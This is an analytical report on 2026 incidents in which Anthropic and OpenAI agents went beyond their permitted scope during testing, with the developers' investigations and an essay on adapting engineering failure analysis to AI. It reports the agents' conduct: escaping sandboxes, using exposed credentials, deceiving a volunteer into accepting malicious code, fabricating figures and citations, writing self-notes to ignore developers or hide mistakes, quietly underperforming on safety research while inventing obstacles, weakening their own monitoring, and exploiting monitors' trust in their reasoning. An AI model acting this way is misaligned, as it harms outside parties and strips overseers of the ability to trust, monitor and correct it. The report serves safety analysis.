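Most of the incidents did share a general pattern. Like OpenAI's agents, the models looked elsewhere when the permitted route was blocked. Opus 4.6 and the research model had lost their targets, and Opus 4.7 had failed to find its flag. The early Opus 4.6 first tried to quit, and later tried seven more times. When Anthropic gave the research model a valid way to quit soon after its target disappeared, the model always quit. A working way to quit might therefore have prevented two of the four incidents without any change to the models.

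The replays should be discounted somewhat because they began partway through a run, so a model might have continued a course of action mainly because it was already in the transcript. Anthropic also relied on other AI models to classify many of the results. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

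### How often it happens depends on the test

The behaviour appeared in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched, or about one in 23,500. Most of those runs probably did not combine an open connection with a task the model could not finish, so this rate may understate how often the behaviour occurs when both are present. In a later simulation, Anthropic deliberately created that combination by placing the only solution outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 12 to 39 per cent for seven other Claude models.

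Those percentages are probably too high to apply elsewhere, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and models that concluded they were in a simulation were right. Still, all eight models faced the same kind of test, so the large gap between Mythos 5 and the others suggests that the model matters as well as the setup.

The ranking changed in another test, which measured attempts to escape a sandbox during ordinary programming work. Anthropic names Mythos 5 as the worst there too, but its figures are 59 per cent for Mythos 5 and 70 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6. The newer Mythos 5.1 made no attempts. If one general tendency explained everything, the models should have ranked in roughly the same order in both tests.

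### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests from 25 to 28 July, which help to separate the effects of the models from those of Irregular's equipment. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. Neither an accidental connection nor Irregular's environment can therefore explain what happened in these tests. AISI had also switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that block dangerous requests and actions.

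AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* rightly distinguishes the incident from a sandbox escape, because AISI had given the agents the access they misused.

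The split of 17 actions to two exaggerates the difference between the models, because one run can contain many actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that both Sol actions came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

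If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to this behaviour and every run were independent, the chance of Sol accounting for at most one of the ten runs would be about 1.7 per cent. That would be fairly good evidence that they differ.

But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and other material that later agents found and reused, and most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained activity. OpenAI adds that one of Sol's actions used access that another developer's agent had left in public. If the nine Mythos 5 runs amounted to three separate starts, the same calculation would give 39 per cent, which is no evidence of a difference.

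The sample provides even less evidence about the other five models. They had about nine runs each on average, and a model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still show no misconduct in nine runs about 8 per cent of the time. The tests were also not designed to compare misconduct. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think no permitted solution existed. If Mythos 5 received more of those instructions than Sol did, part of the difference between them would come from the test.

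Some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly, so a faulty task does not fully explain what happened. AISI acknowledges that it had neither told the agents how they could use the internet nor forbidden them to deceive people. It is still unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal their actions in the four incidents it studied. At AISI, however, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless when someone publicly questioned its code. Anthropic has not yet assessed the AISI runs.

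### What Anthropic changed by 31 August

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four independent model failures. That explains how the models got access, but in the AISI runs one of the same models also misused access it had deliberately been given. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) takes both explanations seriously and has separate remedies for each.

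| Change | Explanation it assumes |
|---|---|
| Isolate tests from the internet by default and verify this before each evaluation | Misconfiguration |
| Ask all outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to follow common rules | A weakness in test arrangements that several companies may share |
| Confirm that every task can be solved | A broken task that triggers a tendency in the model |
| State limits as instructions, not as claims about the environment | Misleading instructions, given to a model that would obey clear ones |
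| Block suspicious actions as they happen, end the task and alert a person | Models that will sometimes try to leave |
| Pause higher-risk training environments and add monitoring | Behaviour learned in training |

Anthropic had also paused outside security tests of unreleased models. By 31 August it had resumed them under the new rules, before completing its assessment of the models. Isolation, like the steel enclosure around the 787's battery, does not require investigators to find the cause, but it would not help in tests like AISI's that deliberately allow internet access. For those, Anthropic says it will work with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits.

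The clearer instructions may be less reliable than they sound. In the replays, a reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of cases when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted more than a thousand actions. Anthropic inserted these reminders into runs that had already gone wrong, so a rule given at the start might work better, or might lose its effect in the same way.

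Monitoring has a similar weakness when the monitor reads the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. The model and the monitor were meant to be separate safeguards, but both failed because of the same false claim. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, although Anthropic built them after the incidents and knew what they had to detect.

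The changes to training depend on a less certain diagnosis. Anthropic suspects that training environments that reward cheating contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments known to allow cheating, and in simulations that model attacked outside systems in ways that the original did not. But in a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, Mythos 5 never attacked, while a version of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat attacked in 38 per cent of runs. Cheating in training may therefore not explain why Mythos 5 was worse than related models.

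Anthropic had begun repairing its training environments before any of this became known. It froze changes to them for about a month in April and flagged more than 10 per cent for faults such as loopholes and broken tasks. After the July incidents, it paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand.

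## OpenAI's later incident reports and its decisions to pause and resume

OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach as an outlier, but more cases soon followed. In early September 2026, researchers and journalists revealed that the company's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about this for weeks. The company had treated the breach as a security incident and the wiki as a research finding. This distinction made some sense because the breach had done more harm to outsiders, but it meant that two examples of the same behaviour went through different procedures.

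### Six reports of misbehaviour

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with its first six reports. Any employee can now flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which usually involve other organisations, will take longer. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what to disclose. But the company had already signed a European code of practice that sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

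Two of the six reports concern notes that models wrote to themselves. During a long task, a model may summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. An unreleased model from the Astra family, which succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol, put improper instructions into 27 such summaries during training. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the model instructed itself to ignore messages from its developers and to "feel no obligation to be subservient". GPT-5.6 Sol had written notes instructing itself to hide mistakes. OpenAI said only that this happened "many" times.

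Two more reports describe invented evidence. A model that needed earnings figures for a California county searched public code for exposed API keys, passwords that let a program use an online service. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. Another model had solved a problem with its own code but had no web page to cite, so it uploaded a file to a public site and cited that. The earliest case of this kind was in October 2025.

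The last two reports describe models sharing information through forbidden channels. Models in separate training tasks used OpenAI's internal package store as a message board, as agents had done in May. A group of cooperating agents, whose instructions allowed only local files, uploaded a workbook to public sites because they could not open one another's files.

These cases weaken the claim that July's behaviour needed a rare combination of events. They involve several models and ordinary work such as looking up statistics, and one began nine months before the breach. In at least four, the model seems to have been unable to finish the task as instructed, and rewarding models for reporting that they are stuck might have helped there. That seems less likely to have stopped the Astra model from telling itself to ignore its developers. Blocking the public internet should have prevented the fake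 citation, the uploaded workbook and the search for keys, but would not have affected the notes or the internal message board.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because the company had too few security controls and its models had improved faster than it expected. Many security experts also think basic controls would have prevented many of the incidents. Both factors Chen named could affect every model OpenAI trains. They explain how a model could do more without being stopped, but not why it would hide its mistakes.

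### What the different totals count

Within weeks, public estimates of the number of incidents ranged from six to tens of thousands. News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke of "dozens" of cases after OpenAI agents accessed Australian and US government websites. OpenAI did not consider its agents' actions on the US sites to be breaches, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026).

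Unnamed sources cited by Axios gave the largest figure, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, *Scoop*, 26 September 2026). In October OpenAI said it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). In November California said OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

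| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 6 | Reports that OpenAI chose to publish first, some covering many events |
| "Dozens" | Cases of agents accessing information without authorisation |
| Tens of thousands | Problematic steps by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including failed attempts and some tests designed to provoke them |
| More than 100 | Outside organisations that OpenAI had informed |
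| More than 80 | Losses of control during testing that, according to California, OpenAI had admitted |

The Axios figure and the earlier "dozens" are counts of different things, though the critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, treated the first as a correction of the second. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in which it could not otherwise solve the task. At that rate, a company that ran 500,000 tests would record 7,500 attempts. Anthropic's first search found real break-ins in about one in 23,500 runs, and at that rate the same company would record only about 21 break-ins. Changing what counts as an incident can therefore raise the total from dozens to thousands even if the models' behaviour stays the same.

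The sources say that "most" of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. Marcus also reasonably asks about the rest, but the total doesn't show what happened in those cases. To learn anything about causes, investigators would need to sort the incidents by model version, task and training run, and to know how many runs had no incidents.

### Astra's weaker work on safety research

On 4 November OpenAI reported a different kind of fault in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Staff had noticed on 20 August that Astra did AI safety research poorly. It added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a detailed account in Chinese, describes a researcher whose study of sabotage by AI models stalled for days with Astra, then progressed quickly with another model.

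To test the suspicion, OpenAI prepared pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research into making models more capable. It then scored the work against criteria hidden from the model. Astra met about 10 per cent of the criteria on the safety versions and 16 per cent on the others. GPT-5.6 Sol showed practically no difference.

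OpenAI next removed certain runs from the comparison to see what accounted for the six-point gap:

- Without the runs in which Astra openly refused, the gap was 5 points.
- Without those in which its written reasoning also showed a decision to withhold help, the gap was 4.7 points.
- Without any run in which it expressed even a brief ethical doubt, the gap was 0.75 points.

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which Astra expressed some doubt but never said it would do less. This doesn't prove that the doubt caused the poor work, because the tasks that raised doubts may have differed in other ways, and removing them leaves a less closely matched set.

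Records of employees' everyday use of Astra showed a similar pattern. Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 per cent of safety requests and 0.11 per cent of capability requests. Astra openly refused 1.63 per cent of safety requests and 0.56 per cent of capability requests, and ethical doubts appeared in 7.9 per cent and 2.9 per cent respectively. All three were between two and three times as common in safety work, as one might expect if they came from the same reluctance. But the safety and capability requests were not matched, and safety researchers may ask for more things that look dangerous, such as ways to evade a monitor.

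### The search for a cause

OpenAI found two possible causes in Astra's training. The gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and in some tests one grader scored undisclosed underperformance more favourably than an open refusal or a full attempt. Training on a particular set of examples also made the model more likely to invent restrictions or stop work on safety grounds.

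When OpenAI subtracted the changes that this dataset had made to the model's weights, Astra did better on safety research and the gap disappeared. That is stronger evidence than a correlation, but further experiments did not show that the dataset alone explained the behaviour. Subtracting the weight changes also differs from retraining without the examples, because later training builds on earlier training. If the dataset came first, it may have created a tendency that the grader then strengthened. Both would then be necessary, so removing either might prevent the behaviour. OpenAI has not established this and says the exact cause is still uncertain.

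The finding also complicates the explanation of the July breach, because a single tendency to persist can't explain both failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face persisted too long, whereas Astra gave up too easily and did not admit it. Grading may connect the two, since OpenAI found that its training had rewarded forbidden workarounds in the first case and that a grader had favoured hidden underperformance in the second. Checking whether graders reward concealment would be a more specific remedy for both than "better alignment", although engineers might still have to correct each grader separately.

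### Over-caution or a deeper problem?

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, thinks the simplest explanation is that Astra finds these tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly (quoted in the newsletter thezvi). Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, as expected if he is right. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or trying to strategically obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that didn't appear in the written reasoning.

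One user's experience fits this explanation less well. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, said Astra seemed to put subtle mistakes into videos about AI risk but not into videos for a youth arts project. Making videos about AI risk doesn't involve building anything dangerous. This is weak evidence because he had no controlled comparison and admitted to disliking OpenAI.

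Nate Soares of MIRI thinks developers wouldn't see a surprise like this if they had only one or two faults left to fix. To him, it suggests that "you have no idea what's going on in there". He and Williams could both be right, since Williams is explaining Astra's motive and Soares is judging how well developers understand their models. Even well-meaning reluctance would show that safety training can have unintended effects. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, adds that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

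OpenAI's view of Astra at its launch in early September gives some support to Soares's argument. The system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, called Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour. But the company's monitors had not flagged the underperformance as misalignment. A lower count of flagged cases can reflect better behaviour or misbehaviour that the monitor misses. Staff had already raised the problem by the launch, and Transformer quotes Williams as "very worried" about sabotage around that time.

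On the other side, OpenAI's researchers noticed the fault in ordinary use, measured it and found a change that removed the gap, which looks like normal debugging. We can't infer from one surprise how many others remain, but Soares's case will grow stronger if each new model has a fault that its predecessor did not.

According to tv3.lt, OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring of their own work in October. The company said it had no satisfactory explanation but was considering whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid oversight.

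### California's lawsuit and the sceptics

On 16 November California sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the July breach "only one of 80 known incidents". The state wants financial penalties and a court order requiring safer testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office considers the breach "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

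Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That is as vague a shared cause as poor management was at GM. The complaint about the testing environment is more specific. But Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 cases, so the state can't yet show that one change would have prevented them.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the company's technical report and new safeguards, and to the outside investigation. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

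If other developers have the same problem, OpenAI's culture is probably not the whole explanation. But a shared problem would also make unrelated accidents a less likely explanation, because it suggests that something in how the industry trains or tests agents produces this behaviour. It wouldn't rebut the charge that OpenAI could have supervised its own tests better.

The newsletter AI Central is more sceptical of the incidents themselves and argues that each one "deflated" on closer examination. For example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website, but a spam filter caught it. OpenAI's agents made unauthorised edits on wikis run by Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, but changed nothing the public could see. The newsletter also argues that news coverage distorts the risk because nobody reports the many times AI systems work normally.

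The criticism of the coverage is fair, since a count of failures means little without the number of successes. But not all of the individual cases turn out to be trivial. Wikimedia believes that millions of automated requests from the agents may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It is also hard to infer much about a failure's cause from how little harm it did. The spam filter stopped the false tip from reaching the police, but the model could still invent another. GM's engineers had similarly dismissed the Cobalt's stalls as minor.

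### The August pause

OpenAI took three actions in August and September that resemble grounding a fleet.

| Action | Trigger | Condition for going ahead | Was the cause known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August training pause | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability | Higher security and safety standards | Likely contributors, but no retraining test |
| September pause | A research model reached the internet and the automatic stop failed | More safeguards and "alignment improvements" | The network fault was, but not the reason the model exploited it |
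| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | The model exceeded its permission and misreported its work | Meeting the company's standard for release | No, OpenAI still planned to investigate |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the two triggers for the August pause. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. It then resumed smaller jobs, but its largest planned run remained "on hold" (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI's *path to astra* says the large run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

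Restarting in stages was better than restarting everything at once because the smaller jobs could reveal problems before the largest run began. But OpenAI published its explanation of the Hugging Face breach only two days before that run restarted, and the explanation didn't include a test of OpenAI's changes to training.

### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, another research model in training reached the internet. It was supposed to be offline, but it sent questions to a public chatbot through the training environment's DNS resolver, a service that looks up the addresses of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run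 continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it.

Detection had improved greatly since July, when agents were online for days before OpenAI started to investigate, but the response was still slow. If OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts applied here, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A spokesperson told Mills that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had "additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place". During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate with agents that should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

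OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Testing the defences by attacking them was sensible, as it was for the 787's battery enclosure, but the result applies only to routes the testing agents found and to agents no more skilled than they were.

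The Tribune and The Straits Times both describe security repairs, but neither mentions the promised alignment improvements. Outside evidence is also limited. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

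OpenAI also had a conflict of interest in deciding when to resume, because a pause mostly hurts the company, while much of the harm from restarting too early may fall on outsiders. AI Central quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying that the company would not "take ourselves far off the frontier". This doesn't show that 11 days was too short, but it is a good reason for outsiders to check that OpenAI has met its condition for resuming.

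### The release OpenAI shelved

In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had become better at completing difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. Its accounts of what it had done were also less reliable. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that Astra was not the model involved in the 20 September incident.

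OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said developers had to balance staying within permitted limits against "avoiding laziness", according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. This suggests the two results could be linked, because training a model to push through obstacles may also teach it to push through limits. That is only a hypothesis, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate why the model had become worse.

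Shelving the model was the easiest of the three decisions to defend. No customers were using the model yet, so OpenAI had nothing to recall, and the company acted on test results without waiting for an accident. The decision did more to protect customers than to protect outsiders from OpenAI's own experiments, since the company did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the system card's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This was a milder or narrower form of one of the faults that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

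In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will study models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. The access can include training data and intermediate versions of a model. Outsiders would need these to check whether a suspected fault in training caused a model's behaviour.

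## How far the engineering tests carry over to AI systems

Engineers developed these tests for products that stay the same for years, follow a written design and don't react to being tested. AI models have none of these properties, so investigators have to adapt most of the tests, though a few work better on AI than on aircraft.

### Counting failures and comparing batches

Every copy of a model version has the same weights, so investigators don't need to look for a bad batch, as those studying Takata's airbags did. But a tendency learned in training may appear only with certain instructions, tools or tasks, and these vary between copies. Investigators can learn more by running the same model in different settings, or different models in the same setting.

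Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a thousand runs of it are more like a thousand flights by one aircraft than single flights by a thousand aircraft. The runs can show how often that model fails under the conditions of those runs, but they are much weaker evidence about the next model. A second copy is also a poor check on the first. METR's chief scientist found the AI analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

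A popular model can complete millions of short tasks quickly, which often provides enough runs, but developers replace models within months, and most of the operating experience then applies to a version that nobody uses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a December 2026 post, warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. OpenAI had already met this problem with a model trained to work for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure during internal use that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access.

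### A product without drawings

Investigators could compare GM's ignition switch with its specification and show that it fell short. AI developers also write down how they want a model to behave, and OpenAI tests whether its models follow such a document, the Model Spec. Such tests can show that a model misbehaved, but there is no specification for what each weight should do, so an investigator can't find a faulty part inside the model by checking it against one.

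The distinction between manufacturing and design defects is also less useful for AI systems, because either kind of fault ends up in the weights of every copy of the model. A fault caused by corrupted data entering a training run by mistake resembles a manufacturing defect, while a bad habit learned in a run that went exactly as planned resembles a design defect.

An AI system can fail after an update even when no single change in it is defective. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several changes which "had looked beneficial individually" might have caused the problem together. A developer can go back to the previous version, as airlines did with the A320's software, but this undoes all the changes and doesn't show which of them mattered.

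### When the model recognises the test

Reproducing a failure is much cheaper with AI. For example, *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes telling the model that OpenAI's researchers will be watching its progress closely, then seeing how its behaviour changes. This is meant to test whether the model knows that OpenAI doesn't want it to attack Hugging Face.

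A model may notice that it is being tested. Researchers use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about how somebody will grade or supervise a task, beyond what the scenario itself contains. OpenAI found that this reasoning increased during some of the reinforcement learning meant to make its models more capable. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests.

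Recognising a test doesn't always make models look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of whether six models respected warnings, in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test with similar situations from anonymised records of Codex use. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57 to 84 per cent of test cases, the models wrote that they were being tested, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of the real cases.

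The models' success seems to have depended more on their guess about the test's purpose than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the genuine warning for an attack. These figures don't prove that the guess caused the result, since the cases in which the purpose was easy to guess may also have been easier in other ways. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

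Models that scored higher on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it gave the wrong failure rate. The more serious difficulty for an accident investigator is that a model may repeat the failure for a different reason. De Havilland's cabin specimen was similarly misleading, because earlier strength tests had changed how it behaved.

Reading a model's reasoning won't always reveal whether it suspected a test. *Following up on our previous work on verbalized eval awareness* reports that models can mention metagaming less often as training continues.

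### How OpenAI combines its evidence

OpenAI uses three methods to measure alignment, and each has a different main weakness.

| Method | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Comparing models and checking whether known faults have returned | They cover only known risks, and models may recognise them |
| Monitoring of training and real use | Finding faults that arise in ordinary work | Monitors miss some misbehaviour, and rare faults take a long time to appear |
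| Audits in which AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour | Finding rare or dangerous faults before they do harm | They don't show how often a fault occurs in real use |

The auditing agents can change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data. When an audit exposes a gap, OpenAI confirms the finding and turns it into a fixed test. During training, it also tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour, and uses that rate to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

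OpenAI also gives different models the same real conversations to continue, while another model imitates the tools' responses. This makes comparisons fairer, but inconsistencies in the imitation can reveal that the situation is artificial.

Using several methods is sensible, but they can share weaknesses. A model that is good at recognising artificial situations could produce misleading results in the fixed tests, the simulated conversations and probably the audits. Observing real use avoids that problem, but when a safeguard blocks an action, OpenAI cannot see what the model would have done next.

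### Evident and hidden failures

Reliability engineers distinguish *evident failures*, which operators notice in normal use, from *hidden failures*, which they don't. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay giving a former ExxonMobil engineer's own views, illustrates the difference with a flat tyre. A driver soon notices a flat tyre while driving but may not discover that the spare is flat until she needs it. A hidden failure differs from a latent defect in that the part has already failed.

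The essay argues that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Suppose developers put a model in a situation where it could gain by deceiving them, and it deceives them. They have learned something important. If they then train the model until it passes that test, they may make it more honest, or they may make it better at recognising the test or concealing the deception, and the passing score would be the same either way.

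Ezell and colleagues cite experimental work in which researchers penalised models for reasoning about reward hacking, and the models learned to hide undesirable behaviour. This shows that a repair can have that effect, but not how often it does.

Investigators can keep some tests out of training and use them to check the repair. Suppose a repair has an 80 per cent chance of removing a fault and a 20 per cent chance of hiding it. If a model with the hidden fault would fail a new test half the time, a pass lowers the chance of a hidden fault from 20 to about 11 per cent. A second, independent pass lowers it to about 6 per cent. But if the model detects both tests by the same cue, the second pass barely lowers the chance further.

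OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) shows the value and limits of broad testing. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about general rules against scheming before acting. Across varied tests, the share of cases in which a model withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. A repair that taught the models to pass only one test would be unlikely to produce such a drop across varied tests. However, some serious failures remained, and OpenAI acknowledged that the models' greater awareness of being tested might have affected the result.

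Safety training can work in some contexts and fail in others, so held-out tests are a good reply to the essay's argument only if they differ from the training in the cues that matter. If developers train on a held-out test after a model fails it, they will need a new one.

### New ways to group failures

Developers who find hundreds of failures need a rule for deciding which are the same. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest several. Under one, a failure counts as new if the measures adopted for earlier failures would not address it. This is close to the same-fix test, applied to each failure as it arrives. The result can depend on which measure comes first. If a developer begins by cutting off the system's internet access, many later failures will count as old, but they would count as new if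 it had begun by patching the problem for one website.

Li and colleagues use the rule to decide when a developer has tested enough, by estimating the chance that the next task will produce a new kind of failure. The classic Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of tasks. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably more to find. Their method gives an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it. In its basic form, the method assumes that the test tasks resemble those the system will be given in use, but an extension allows for known differences. If the developer retrains the model after a failure, much of the earlier evidence will no longer apply.

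*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) groups failures by mechanism. Its program proposes a cause for each failure, then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject or file format. When there are at least three siblings, the program attributes the error to the agent if it recurs in two-thirds of them, and to the original task if it recurs in none. Another model then compares pairs of failures and judges whether they share a mechanism.

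Testing a proposed cause on new tasks is better than reading one transcript, but three sibling tasks can easily miss an uncommon tendency. An agent that makes an error in 10 per cent of attempts has a 39 per cent chance of never repeating it in three attempts at each of the three tasks. The program would then wrongly attribute the error to the original task.

Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness, and produced 536 descriptions of shared errors. Human reviewers accepted 90 per cent of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3 per cent of similar but wrong ones. The number of descriptions depends partly on how alike the failures in a group must be, because a stricter setting can split broad groups into smaller ones.

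### One list of failures, three counts

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails in six of them:

1. It analyses a spreadsheet but never saves the CSV file it was asked for.
2. It queries a database but never saves the JSON file it was asked for.
3. It tries to save a report, but the attempt fails and it doesn't notice.
4. It can't open a source, so it invents the figures.
5. It can't open a source, so it uses a colleague's password.
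6. It can't open a source, so it uses a password found in public code.

Grouping by mechanism puts failures 1 and 2 together, and failures 5 and 6 together. Grouping by mitigation can produce larger groups. Checking that the file exists before the task ends would catch the first three failures, even though the third has a different mechanism. Rewarding the agent for reporting an unavailable source might prevent the last three.

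| Grouping rule | Separate faults | Faults seen only once | Good-Turing chance of a new fault next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every difference counts | 6 | 6 | 6% |
| Same mechanism | 4 | 2 | 2% |
| Same mitigation | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every row. A developer who wants to release the agent could choose the coarsest grouping and report that no new faults are likely. But the estimate of zero rests on the assumption that the change in training works. If that change stopped the invented figures but not the use of passwords, there would be three faults, one of them seen only once, and the estimate would be 1 per cent.

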